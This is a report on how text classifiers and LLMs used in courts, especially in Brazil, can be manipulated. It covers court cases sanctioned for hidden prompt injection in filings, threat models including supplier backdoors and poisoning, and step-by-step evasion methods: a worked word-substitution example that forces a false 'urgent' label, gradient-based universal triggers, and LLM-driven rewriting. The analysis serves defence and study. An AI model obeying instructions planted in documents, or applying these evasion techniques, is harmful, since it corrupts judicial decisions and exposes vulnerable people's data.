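# Manipulation of text classifiers that handle personal data in courts and legal work

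## Text classifiers in courts and the personal data they read

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "urgent" or "confidential". Courts use text classifiers to route filings, identify urgent cases and mark records that the public may not see. Investigators and law firms use them to search evidence and review contracts. Some classifiers are small models built only to classify text. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are general models that follow written instructions and produce text. An LLM that labels a filing can also summarise it or draft a decision on it.

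People who write court documents usually want something from the court, and how software sorts a document can help or hurt them. Some therefore have a reason to manipulate the software by changing a document, or the data a model learns from or searches, so that the model errs in their favour. A Brazilian court has already imposed sanctions over a filing that contained hidden instructions to an AI. Court files also contain home addresses, diagnoses and criminal records, often of people who did not write the documents, so an error can expose someone who has no part in the dispute.

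### From text to label

A trained classifier works in a fixed sequence. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. From those numbers the model computes a raw score, z, for every label. A function named softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

score of a label = e^z for that label ÷ the sum of e^z over all labels

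Suppose a request gets a raw score of 2 for "urgent" and 1 for "routine". Softmax converts these to 0.73 and 0.27. The software then compares the 0.73 with a threshold that the court or its supplier has chosen. The request goes into the urgent queue if the threshold is 0.5, but into the ordinary queue if it is 0.8. Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes the court would rather make, even if no judge ever sees the setting. The 0.73 can be read as a 73% chance that the request is urgent only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes.

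BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is the best-known base for such models. Developers take a BERT-type model that has already learned general patterns of language and train it further on labelled examples, say several thousand old petitions with the category that a clerk gave each one. The model learns which wording goes with each category. It processes a sentence demanding urgent treatment as more text to classify, not as an instruction, so the sentence affects the score only as similar wording did in training. The model is still vulnerable to changes in wording, because a filing that makes the same request in terms rare among the training examples can fall on the other side of the threshold. The original BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly a page, so developers have to cut or split longer documents.

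To classify a document with an LLM, the developer writes an instruction ("choose one of these four categories") and adds the document, and the LLM generates the name of a category. This needs no labelled examples, and the developer can change the categories in a minute. But the LLM receives the instruction and the document as one stream of text, with nothing that firmly separates the court's instruction from a litigant's words, so an instruction inside the document can change the label. The LLM may also produce a label that is not on the list, or a different label on a second run. Many set-ups return only the label, without a score, so the court has no threshold to adjust. Developers can ask the LLM how confident it is, but it generates that number as text too, and the number may not match how often the label is right.

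So a court that tests its trained classifier on reworded petitions learns very little about how well an LLM would do the same job, and vice versa.

### What courts and lawyers use them for

Brazil best illustrates the scale, with more court filings than people can read promptly. Its courts began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). Campos's *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (2026) reports that the number of new cases rose by 61% over 16 years, while the number of judges rose by only 18%, to 16,108. For its productivity target, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, counted 29.9 million cases assigned to courts in 2025, according to its *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026).

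CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in 43 Brazilian courts. Of these, 128 began in 2024 or 2025, and 92 are already in regular use. The projects include 59 that classify documents or cases, 69 that summarise and 56 that write drafts, orders or judgments. These groups overlap because courts could name up to five tasks for each project. Courts described 82 projects as generative and 57 as predictive or analytical.

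The simplest use of text classifiers in courts is routing documents. Since May 2024, the São Paulo state court (TJSP) has offered lawyers a tool that reads a petition as they file it and suggests a category. The tool only sorts petitions, and its aims are quicker filing and fewer petitions under vague headings, according to TJSP's *Inteligência Artificial (IA) de Sugestão de Classificação da Petição* (2024).

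Urgency triage uses the same technology with different labels. The state court of Ceará (TJCE, 2025) describes in a technical note how triage can work. Language software identifies the parties, the type of case and what the filer wants, and a model trained on past cases sends the file to the right unit. CNJ's list has 19 projects under "triage and distribution" but no separate figure for urgency, so it is unclear how many Brazilian courts use software to decide which cases wait.

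Some confidentiality tools label whole records. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the final court for most questions of federal law, has bought a system that finds and classifies data according to the country's data protection law (STJ, *Relatório do Presidente*, 2026). Redaction tools label single words and phrases, so that a court can publish a judgment without the names. Luxembourg's public prosecutor released one, JUANO, in July 2022. In the routine that Terzidou (2023) describes in *Automated Anonymization of Court Decisions*, a clerk uploads the decision, the model marks personal data and proposes replacements, and the clerk checks them. JUANO masks the names of defendants, witnesses and victims but not those of judges, prosecutors and clerks, so it has to identify each person's role as well as the name. Austria and Finland have built similar tools.

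Some systems predict how a case will be decided. Prosecutors in the city of Buenos Aires have used Prometea, which compares a new file with earlier ones, predicts the ruling and drafts an opinion to match. In Brazil, CNJ counts 23 projects in data analysis and "jurimetrics", the statistical study of court decisions, but this category covers more than prediction.

The stakes outside the courtroom are often commercial. In Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved the use of software to search about three million electronic documents for evidence. Lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, a model scores the rest, and reviewers concentrate on the highest-scoring documents. By 2017, the bank JPMorgan Chase was using a program named COIN to extract terms from commercial loan agreements.

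Some courts also use AI tools to draft decisions. STJ received 508,666 cases in 2025 for 33 judges, and between February 2025 and June 2026 its staff drafted 261,117 decisions with the help of STJ Logos, the court's own generative system. Amazonas has a smaller project, Arandu Gabinete, which was still a pilot in July 2026. It organises the documents in a file, makes a first analysis and proposes a draft, with mandatory human supervision, according to *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM* (Gusmão, 2026). If a tool that only sorts files gets a label wrong, the file goes to the wrong desk, where someone may notice. But if the same tool also analyses the file and drafts the decision, the mistake can carry through to the text the judge edits, and the judge may have no separate label to question.

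### Protected personal data and sealed cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information can meet this definition without including a name. *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a guide from the Norwegian welfare agency NAV, points out that the definition applies regardless of how sensitive the information seems, and advises treating a text as personal data even after the names are removed.

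Two further articles restrict the use of data that can do particular harm. Article 9 covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It forbids their use unless a listed exception applies, and one exception covers legal claims and courts acting in their judicial capacity. Article 10 covers criminal convictions and offences, and allows the use of this data only under official control or where the law authorises it with safeguards. In GC and Others v CNIL (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 10 also covers information about criminal proceedings against a person, whether or not the person was convicted.

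Sealing is an older protection, in which the law or a judge closes a case file to the public, often leaving it open only to the parties and their lawyers. Terzidou explains that Finland gives everyone access to trial documents except those that are secret, for instance because they contain sensitive information. Brazil's code of civil procedure closes divorce and custody cases, among others. "Protected personal data" here means information about an identifiable person whose use the law restricts on any of these grounds.

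The legal category of personal data does not reliably show how dangerous its disclosure would be. A home address is ordinary personal data under Article 4, and neither Article 9 nor Article 10 mentions it, but it may be the most dangerous detail in the file for someone hiding from a violent relative.

Court files collect such material because claims depend on facts that involve other people. NAV examines one judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a widower's claim for benefits. The judgment gives his year of birth and home town, the date of his wife's death, the birth years of two children and the amount of child benefit he received. It includes the children's details even though they did not go to court. A shop's customers hand over their own details, but a victim appears in a court file because someone committed a crime, a witness because a court can compel testimony, and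 a child because the parents are fighting over custody. These people may never learn that the file exists or that software has read it.

Of the 157 Brazilian projects, 22 handle secret or sealed data regularly and 53 occasionally. A companion survey of 51 courts, CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), found Google's Gemini in use at 24 and OpenAI's GPT models at 21. Twelve of the 51 relied on personal accounts, half of them free, instead of a court-held licence. Nineteen said they put no sealed data into their AI tools, and eleven said they remove identities at the source. Removing identities has a limit as a precaution, because a classifier used to identify confidential documents may have to read them before anyone has protected them.

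### Counting the errors

The table gives invented results for one classifier at two thresholds, applied to 1,000 requests of which 50 are urgent. A false negative is an urgent request that the classifier leaves in the ordinary queue, and a false positive is a routine request that it flags as urgent.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and flagged (true positives) | 40 | 48 |
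| Urgent but missed (false negatives) | 10 | 2 |
| Routine but flagged (false positives) | 20 | 102 |
| Routine and not flagged (true negatives) | 930 | 848 |
| Recall: share of urgent requests that the classifier flags | 80% | 96% |
| Precision: share of flagged requests that are urgent | 67% | 32% |
| False positive rate: share of routine requests that it flags | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| Accuracy: share of all requests with the right label | 97% | 89.6% |

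The lower threshold identifies eight people whom the higher one would have left waiting, but its accuracy is worse. A program that called every request routine would miss all 50 and still be 95% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when the cases that matter are rare, yet suppliers like to report it. *Secure use of judicial documents thanks to AI* (Merkinger-Boira, 2025), written for the company that helped build Austria's redaction tool, puts the tool's accuracy at over 90%, but that figure does not show how many names the tool misses.

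Small error rates also produce many errors at national scale. A false positive rate of 2.1% across Brazil's 29.9 million yearly cases would mean roughly 600,000 false alarms, each of them work for a clerk. Outsiders can seldom check such figures for real tools, because only 13 of the 157 Brazilian projects publish performance reports and 48 have no formal performance measures. Even a published recall of 96% would normally be an average over ordinary filings by people who were not trying to fool the classifier, and someone who is trying needs to find only one wording that works.

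### An invented protection-order case

In this report's running example, which is invented, a woman asks a court in an EU country for an order to keep her former partner away from her. Her request contains her new address, an account of two assaults, a hospital letter that mentions a fracture and treatment for depression, the name of her son's school, and a statement from a neighbour. The former partner's lawyer later files a reply with attachments. The address is personal data under Article 4, the hospital letter falls under Article 9, and the accusation of assault becomes Article 10 data about him once criminal proceedings begin.

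Three models handle the file:

- **The urgency classifier** is a small trained model of the BERT type. Requests that score above its threshold go to a duty judge the same day, and the others wait about two weeks.
- **The confidentiality classifier** is an LLM with an instruction to label each document "public", "parties only" or "withheld from the other party". The page with the address needs the third label, because the former partner is himself a party.
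- **The summariser** is an LLM that condenses the whole file, including his reply, into one page for the judge.

Security engineers divide the damage an attack can do into three kinds. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it. It fails here if the address page is labeled "parties only", and nobody can undo that once he has read the page. Integrity means that records, and the results software derives from them, remain correct. It fails if the request is labeled "routine" or a summary leaves out the hospital letter. Availability means that people can use the system and the file when they need them. Someone who floods the court with filings that all score as urgent damages availability without altering her request, because the duty judge reaches it too late.

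The headings can overlap. The false "routine" label is an integrity failure in the software, but the woman experiences it as a two-week delay. A cautious label can also do harm. If the confidentiality classifier withheld every document from the former partner, the address would be safe, but he would have to answer accusations he could not read.

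## What counts as manipulation, and who could attempt it

A wrong label in the protection-order case could occur with or without an attacker. Manipulation is a deliberate change to a document, a training set or a document collection, meant to make a model err in the attacker's favour. Without a deliberate change intended to cause an error, the court has a different problem, which usually needs a different remedy.

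### Errors without an attacker

If the woman wrote her request herself, without the phrases lawyers use to signal danger, and the urgency classifier scored it too low, that would be an unintended error rather than manipulation. Such errors may be common. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that filings by people without a lawyer differ from lawyers' filings in ways that closely resemble the conditions in which LLMs perform poorly.

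If the classifier gives low scores to such requests in general, perhaps because lawyers wrote most of the petitions it was trained on, the model is biased. The court can correct this only by changing the training data or the design. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy that arise without an adversary. An adversary can still exploit a bias, however. A lawyer who learns that the model favours a certain phrase, and adds it to a weak request so that the request jumps the queue, is manipulating the model.

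Courts are more familiar with careless use of AI than with manipulation of it. For example, a lawyer may file precedents invented by a chatbot without checking them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. In *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), CIJMG, an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts in Brazil, treats such filings as negligence and prompt injection as intentional fraud. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a document so that an LLM obeys them instead of analysing them.

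Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court drew a similar distinction in Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group (August 2026), where a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI systems in white text. According to extracts from the decision in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Spader reasoned that invented citations are a problem with a machine's output, while hidden instructions are a problem with its input. A rule that makes filers check what their AI tools produce therefore does not address a filer who corrupts what someone else's tool reads. The law firm Jones Walker thinks most current AI policies have the same gap.

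Advocacy is harder to separate from manipulation, because it too is a deliberate attempt to get a favourable result. Lawyers choose which facts to stress and even which cases to bring. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) describes this in terms of classifiers. A high court labels cases as won or lost, a lower court learns a rule from those labels, and strategic litigators influence the rule by choosing which cases to bring, in effect selecting the training data. But the cases are real, everyone knows who brought them, and the other side can argue back.

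### Four hard examples

Suppose the woman's lawyer wants the duty judge to see her request the same day, and for the moment that the court sorts requests with an LLM. The lawyer could describe the assaults in emotive words or add a line of search keywords at the end. The lawyer could also write a visible note asking "any AI reviewer" to mark the request as urgent, or hide the same note in white text.

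Spader put most weight on concealment. The judge wrote that Elliott was free to address AI systems in plain words that everyone could read and answer, and that hiding the words was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, an approach to the judge without the other side's knowledge. Under this test, only the hidden note counts as manipulation.

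But an LLM can follow visible instructions as well as hidden ones, and a busy clerk may not reach a visible one on page 40 of an attachment. Evidently with this in mind, the Minas Gerais centre suggests a protective instruction that tells judges' AI tools to reject commands from the parties, whether "hidden or express". Concealment also comes in degrees. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reports a fine over an instruction in a filing at Brazil's Supreme Court, written in small letters that anyone looking closely could read. Not all hidden text is suspicious, either. The Louisiana judge Schlegel points out in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that metadata and failed redactions have left hidden text in legal documents for years.

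Intent better explains why a hidden command is worse than an invented citation. But every advocate intends to influence the outcome, so the test has to be whether the person intended the model to err, which people seldom admit. Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI and called the later hidden messages a joke. Spader did not find this credible, since Elliott kept hiding text after a warning. In *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, Macia (2026) reports that a lawyer at Brazil's Supreme Court did admit the tactic and blamed "anguish".

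Costa (2026), in *Prompt injection e inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, offers a way to avoid having to prove intent. The duty of good faith in Brazil's code of civil procedure is objective, meaning that it judges a person's conduct regardless of what they intended. However, someone whose old template left stray text in the file could also be found in breach.

Elliott based his defence on the instruction's effect. He told Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that there were only two possibilities: either no AI read the filing and the instruction did nothing, or an AI did read it and the audit had succeeded. He left out a third possibility, that an AI reads the instruction, obeys it and misleads whoever relies on the result. Spader confirmed that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had affected no ruling, but imposed a sanction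 anyway because "the wrong lies in the attempt". A test based only on effect would excuse anyone who attempted manipulation but guessed wrong about the court's software. It would also condemn the woman without a lawyer if her unusual wording happened to change the label.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) suggests a better version of the effect test. Its benchmark pairs criminal-law fact patterns with altered versions and records whether the correct label should change. If a new fact brings a case under a different statute, the model should change its answer. A separate test appends text such as a made-up authority or a demand for a particular verdict. This text doesn't change the correct label, so if the model does worse, the added text has swayed it. The woman's request should move up the queue because of a third assault, but not because of a note to an AI reviewer. This test works only where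 people agree on the correct label, and two duty judges may disagree about what is urgent.

It is most practical to define manipulation by the intent to make the model err, treat concealment as strong evidence of that intent, and use the effect to measure the damage. Under this definition, emotive words are advocacy, because they are meant to influence the judge and the model in the same way. They would become manipulation if the lawyer ran fifty versions of a weak request through a copy of the classifier and filed whichever one it wrongly scored as urgent. Whether keywords count as manipulation depends on whether they are true. "Domestic violence" helps the software sort this request correctly, but adding "child abduction" would be manipulation if nobody alleges one, even if the words are clearly visible.

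The visible note is the hardest case to classify. On an urgent request it is clumsy but harmless, since its author is openly asking for the right label. A visible instruction to leave out the other side's arguments would be manipulation, even though anyone could read it. A court can reasonably set its software to ignore all such notes and still punish very few of their authors, because ignoring a note does not harm the person who wrote it. The hidden note counts as manipulation even if the request really is urgent and the label is right, because the model would have based that label on an instruction that nobody else could see or answer.

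### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In court, the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing matter most.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into availability, integrity and privacy, using "privacy" for most of what security engineers usually call confidentiality. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, in *Adversarial natural language processing*, also separate targeted attacks, which aim at a particular result, from attacks that cause errors in general. A litigant's attack is normally targeted, because the litigant wants a specific file to go to a specific queue.

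An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit text and see the output. Partial knowledge is called "gray-box". A litigant facing a classifier that the court trained itself is close to the black-box end. A commercial LLM is easier to prepare for. Many Brazilian courts use Google's Gemini, for example, and anyone can test attacks on it at home, although without the court's own instruction.

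Access means what the attacker can alter or use. An attacker may control the training data, the model, its source code or the texts it receives once in use, or may only be able to query it. Most litigants control only the texts they submit. Querying can also help an attacker, because any tool that shows its answer before the filing is final could let a lawyer compare the results for several drafts. São Paulo's filing tool, for example, suggests a category while the lawyer is filing.

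Attacks can take place while a model is being trained or once it is in use. In court, what an attacker can affect also depends on the order of events, as the invented case shows. The former partner wants the woman's address or, failing that, a weaker case against him. He does not know which models the court uses, and he can add only his reply and its attachments. The urgency classifier has already sorted her request by the time he files them, so he cannot affect that label. The confidentiality classifier is meant to label each document separately. If it does, text in his reply could change the label on the reply, but not the label on the page with her address. The summariser processes his reply together with her documents, so an instruction in the reply could make it leave out the hospital letter. The court should therefore protect the summariser against him first.

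### Who could try, and what they can change

A party or a lawyer has the most obvious opportunity to attempt manipulation. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), which advises Brazilian courts on these attacks, lists places where an instruction can enter a case file, including the body of a petition, attachments, metadata, comments, invisible layers and images that software converts to text. Claimants and defendants both have reason to try. Elliott was suing a company, while *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports a fine for the lawyer of a man accused over the coup-related acts of 8 January in Brazil.

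Parties cannot normally alter the other side's documents or the court's model, but their own documents can reach opposing lawyers' AI as well as the court's. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) notes that opposing lawyers now routinely run incoming documents through AI. Documents written by non-parties can also carry instructions, and CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), the decision approving the advice, mentions manipulated expert reports.

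A party to a contract can attempt manipulation years before any dispute. It writes part of the contract that the other side's software will review, so it can word a harmful clause to look routine or hide text in a draft, and no judge supervises the negotiation. The contract may later reach a court. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which discusses using LLMs to supply terms that a contract leaves open, compares underhanded manipulation of the tool to bribing an expert.

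Investigators obtain a suspect's text by seizing phones and computers, then use models to search it. The suspect can therefore change what is on the devices only before the seizure, and has to guess which tools will read it. Digital forensics has its own threat model for this setting. Manipulation needs a careful definition here because people use slang and nicknames in private messages for ordinary reasons. A code word meant to hide a conversation from other people is concealment, but it counts as manipulation of a model only if the suspect chose it to defeat the software.

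A court insider, such as a clerk or system administrator, may need far less skill. Insiders may be able to mislabel training examples, rewrite the LLM's instruction, add a document to the collection it searches, or raise the urgency threshold so that more of the urgent requests stay in the ordinary queue. An insider who wants to delay one case can misfile it, which is ordinary misconduct, but changing the software affects every later case without anyone touching a file.

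A supplier has the deepest access, because it builds or trains the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that suppliers of model technology may add malicious code, and they describe backdoors, in which corrupted training makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The supplier could lose its contract, so an attack by a dishonest employee or through a compromised component from another company may be more likely than a scheme by the firm. CNJ is also concerned about shared platforms, where a weakness in one court's tool can spread to others.

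An outsider who sees only published decisions cannot alter a pending file but can still attempt re-identification, which means working out who someone is from a record whose names have been removed. Re-identification needs no access to the court's model, so it falls outside the privacy attacks in NIST's classification, which extract information from a model. Outsiders can attempt those attacks only if the court lets the public query its model. If a court's tool searches outside sources, an outsider may also be able to plant a document in one of them.

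NIST divides attacks on predictive models, such as trained classifiers, into three classes. Evasion means rewording an input so that the model gives it the wrong label. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns or retrieves. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. For generative models, NIST also lists direct prompting, where the attacker types to the model, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker reaches the model through material it processes for someone else. Hidden text in a filing is a form of indirect prompt injection. The table lists the three predictive classes and prompt injection, and marks re-identification separately.

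| Attacker | Access | Attack type | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party or lawyer | Own filings and attachments | Evasion, prompt injection | A case jumps the queue, or the judge gets a one-sided summary |
| Contractual counterparty | Contract drafts and files sent to the other side | Evasion, prompt injection | The reviewer misses a harmful clause |
| Suspect | Own messages and files before seizure | Evasion, prompt injection | Investigators miss evidence or pursue the wrong person |
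| Court insider | Training labels, settings, instructions, document collections | Poisoning, privacy attacks, direct changes to settings | Wrong labels across many cases, exposure of sealed data |
| Supplier | The model, its code and its training data | Poisoning (including backdoors), privacy attacks | Errors that only a trigger reveals, leaks of case data |
| Outsider | Published decisions, and sometimes public queries or outside sources | Re-identification, privacy attacks, poisoning of retrieved material | Exposure of a victim or witness, false material in a search |

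### Why a court is not a spam filter

Spam filters were an early target for attacks on text classifiers, and Vassilev and colleagues date poisoning attacks on them to 2008. A spam filter can delete a message and block the sender, and a mistake usually does little harm. But people have a right to file documents with a court, and the court has to read them even if the sender has already attacked its software. Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but let him continue the case on paper. Because of this right, a court also cannot let a detector reject filings on its own, since a false alarm could deny somebody a hearing.

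A court has an advantage over a spam filter because it usually knows who wrote a document and can punish them. A spammer can send a million variants from throwaway addresses and learn from the ones that get through, while a litigant files a few documents under a real name, and these stay on the record for an opponent who has good reason to inspect them. Koebler reports that journalists at 404 Media downloaded Elliott's filings from the Connecticut courts' website and found the hidden text themselves.

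The threat of punishment works less well on someone like Elliott, who continued after a warning. It also does little to prevent evasion, because a court can hardly sanction a lawyer for using unusual adjectives.

### The attackers that researchers study

Technical research has mostly tested attacks using non-legal text. Shaw and colleagues name legal document analysis as a critical application, but the attacks in their overview mostly use data such as news articles, film and restaurant reviews, and spam email. An experimenter can often try many wordings against the model, which few litigants can do. According to Costa, legal scholars in Brazil had written a good deal about ethics and discrimination in judicial AI but almost nothing about prompt injection.

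Brazilian court bodies have since focused on the party who hides instructions in a filing. Both incidents that CNJ describes in its decision involve petitions with hidden instructions, and the attacks in *Which Changes Matter?* also add text to legal inputs. Courts have good reason to study this attacker because the cases are real, but this is also the attacker they are best placed to catch. Spader's court, for example, found Elliott's text because the pages had too much white space.

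CNJ warns about poisoned document collections and recommends security requirements for suppliers, but it describes no incident involving poisoned collections or suppliers. The work on courts covers dishonest insiders, counterparties who plant text in a contract, and lawyers who learn which wording a classifier favours even less. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody is trying, because a well-chosen phrase in ordinary black type leaves no blank space for a clerk to notice.

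## Rewording a document to change its label

A trained classifier scores wording, so changing a visible phrase can change a document's label even if a clerk would read the same meaning in it. Evasion exploits this. Unlike prompt injection, it does not give the model instructions, so a filter that looks for commands will not detect it.

### Searching for the right words

Let f be the classifier, x a document and y its correct label. Let E(x) be the set of texts that a reader would treat as equivalent to x. Evasion means finding a text x′ for which

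x′ is in E(x), and f(x′) ≠ y

The first condition, that x′ is equivalent to x, separates evasion from lying. A litigant can get a request marked urgent by inventing an assault, but this changes what the document says, and "urgent" would be the correct label for the new version. When the two versions are equivalent, the correct label is still y, so any other label is the model's mistake. In a targeted attack, the litigant looks for a rewording that produces a particular wrong label, such as f(x′) = "urgent" or f(x′) = "public".

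Word-substitution attacks search for x′ one word at a time. To rank the words by influence, the attacker deletes each one in turn, runs the text through the model, notes how far the score moves and puts the word back. Starting with the most influential word, the attacker replaces each with the near-synonym that moves the score furthest in the right direction, and stops when the label changes. Attack software normally discards versions that an automatic similarity measure rates as too different from the original. The attacker has to see the model's scores but does not need to know how the model works inside.

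Suppose that in the invented protection-order case the former partner's reply includes a request of his own. He asks the court to "arrange" visits with his son because contact has "lapsed". Nothing about this is urgent, so the correct label is "routine". The court's threshold for "urgent" is 0.8. With only two labels, softmax depends on the gap between the raw score for "urgent" and the raw score for "routine":

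score for "urgent" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap)

His request starts with a gap of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65, so it goes into the ordinary queue. Deleting "arrange" raises the score to 0.71, deleting "lapsed" raises it to 0.69, and deleting "son" barely changes it. "Arrange" and "lapsed" lower the score because they are common in routine family filings. His lawyer replaces "arrange" with "restore", which widens the gap to 1.1 and raises the score to 0.75. Replacing "lapsed" with "been cut off" widens the gap to 1.5 and raises the score to 0.82. The request now goes to the duty judge the same day. This takes the judge's time away from people in danger, and the woman may have hours to answer instead of two weeks. If her own lawyer made similar changes to her request and it crossed the threshold, that would not be evasion, because "urgent" is its correct label.

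The former partner's lawyer would have to start again for the next client. A universal trigger avoids this, because it is a single phrase that changes the label of many documents when someone inserts it. The attacker looks for the phrase t that minimises

the average, over a whole collection of texts x, of L(wanted label, f(x with t inserted))

Here L is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model moves towards the label the attacker wants. The search normally requires a copy of a model whose internals the attacker can inspect, because it uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each word's numerical form would alter the loss. But somebody has to run the search only once. A law firm could then paste the phrase into every template, and the lawyers who used it would not need to know anything about the model.

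### Two early legal experiments

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, tested universal triggers on a model that warns consumers about unfair terms of service. They wanted to make the model classify unfair clauses as fair, a result that a company drafting such terms has reason to want. Their data were 20,417 clauses from the contracts of 100 online platforms, which legal experts had labelled, with about nine fair clauses for every unfair one. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT built on legal text, on one group of contracts, searched for triggers on a second and measured their effect on a third.

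An eight-token trigger cut the model's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. (The paper also gives 80.1% as the F1 score for unfair clauses, which combines precision and recall, so that figure may not be the share of clauses labelled correctly.) Longer triggers worked better than shorter ones, and triggers worked best at the beginning of a clause.

The most effective triggers were strings of unrelated legal words and word fragments that made no sense in context. To test whether readers notice such triggers, Xu and colleagues showed 19 people sets of four sentences and asked which one had been altered. Participants were 21% more accurate and 19% faster with triggers that could include fragments than with triggers the search had tried to limit to whole words. When a stray fragment or special symbol was visible, they found the altered sentence more than 90% of the time. The more natural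 triggers fooled the model somewhat less often, so an attacker has to give up some effectiveness to avoid notice. But the participants came from the researchers' own circle and knew they were looking for an alteration. A tired reviewer reading a long contract without that warning would probably miss more.

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, used word substitution on court cases. Their models predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, which of 14 subject areas a US Supreme Court case belonged to, and whether India's Supreme Court had accepted a petition. They then tried adversarial training, which adds altered documents with their correct labels to the training data and trains the model further. The table gives accuracy for their best design, which splits long documents into overlapping chunks.

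| Cases | Before the attack | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 81.0% | 39.2% | 69.3% |
| US Supreme Court | 78.0% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| Supreme Court of India | 74.9% | 37.2% | 58.3% |

Adversarial training recovered 72% of the lost accuracy on the European cases and a little over half on the other two sets. It changed accuracy on unaltered documents only slightly, with a drop from 74.9% to 71.5% on the Indian cases and a small rise on the European cases. A simpler remedy, adding paraphrases made by translating the texts into French and back, brought accuracy under attack to only 46.1% on the European cases.

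The recovery may be smaller in practice than reported. Raj and Devi tested the retrained models on 1,000 altered examples "as earlier", so it is unclear whether the attack searched again for weaknesses in the new model, as a real attacker would. The altered text also has flaws. In one sample, the attack changed "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell", which a lawyer would not write.

Both experiments are dated: they attacked BERT-type models, and their accuracy figures don't show how a current LLM would perform. The experiments are still relevant to courts that run small trained classifiers, like the urgency model in the invented case. Researchers have also tested confidentiality labels, using NATO documents.

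### Would a litigant go to the trouble?

Many security researchers think such experiments exaggerate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and objects that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to carry them out. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues expressed a similar view in a collaboration between industry and academia, writing that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack.

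One reason for doubt is the number of attempts required. A well-known algorithm needs about 140,000 queries to alter one film review successfully, according to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), and no litigant can submit a petition that many times. Another reason is the quality of the text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four widely used methods and found that a large fraction of their replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The methods ignored that one word can have several senses, and the grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms. By the definition above, many published "successes" are not evasion, because the new text is not in E(x).

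This is a good argument against algorithms, but it is much weaker against people who reword texts by hand. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people did about as well as the best algorithms and needed only a handful of queries. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* puts the average at 10.9 queries and finds that people chose replacements closer in meaning than most algorithms did. A lawyer whose filing software suggests a category before submission could easily test that many drafts.

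LLMs can now do the rewording. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) had one LLM rewrite short factual claims while another improved its instructions after each failure. The targets were fact-checking systems that answered only "true" or "false", and the attackers had ten attempts per claim. A rewrite counted only if it kept the claim's core assertion and read as normal English. The attack succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against modern systems based on LLMs, while word-swapping attacks managed at most 3.9%. That comparison is uneven because word-swapping attacks need scores, which these systems didn't give, so they had to be developed on substitute models. The claims were only a sentence or two long, so the same rates may not apply to a twenty-page petition. Still, the attack needs only ten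 yes-or-no answers and produces readable text, so it avoids both problems that the sceptics raise.

Some attackers may not need to query the court's model. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), strings found using one open model also fooled other companies' code-checking models, unchanged, 44% to 99% of the time. Transfer between court classifiers may be less reliable, because a legal brief leaves less room than program code for edits that make no difference.

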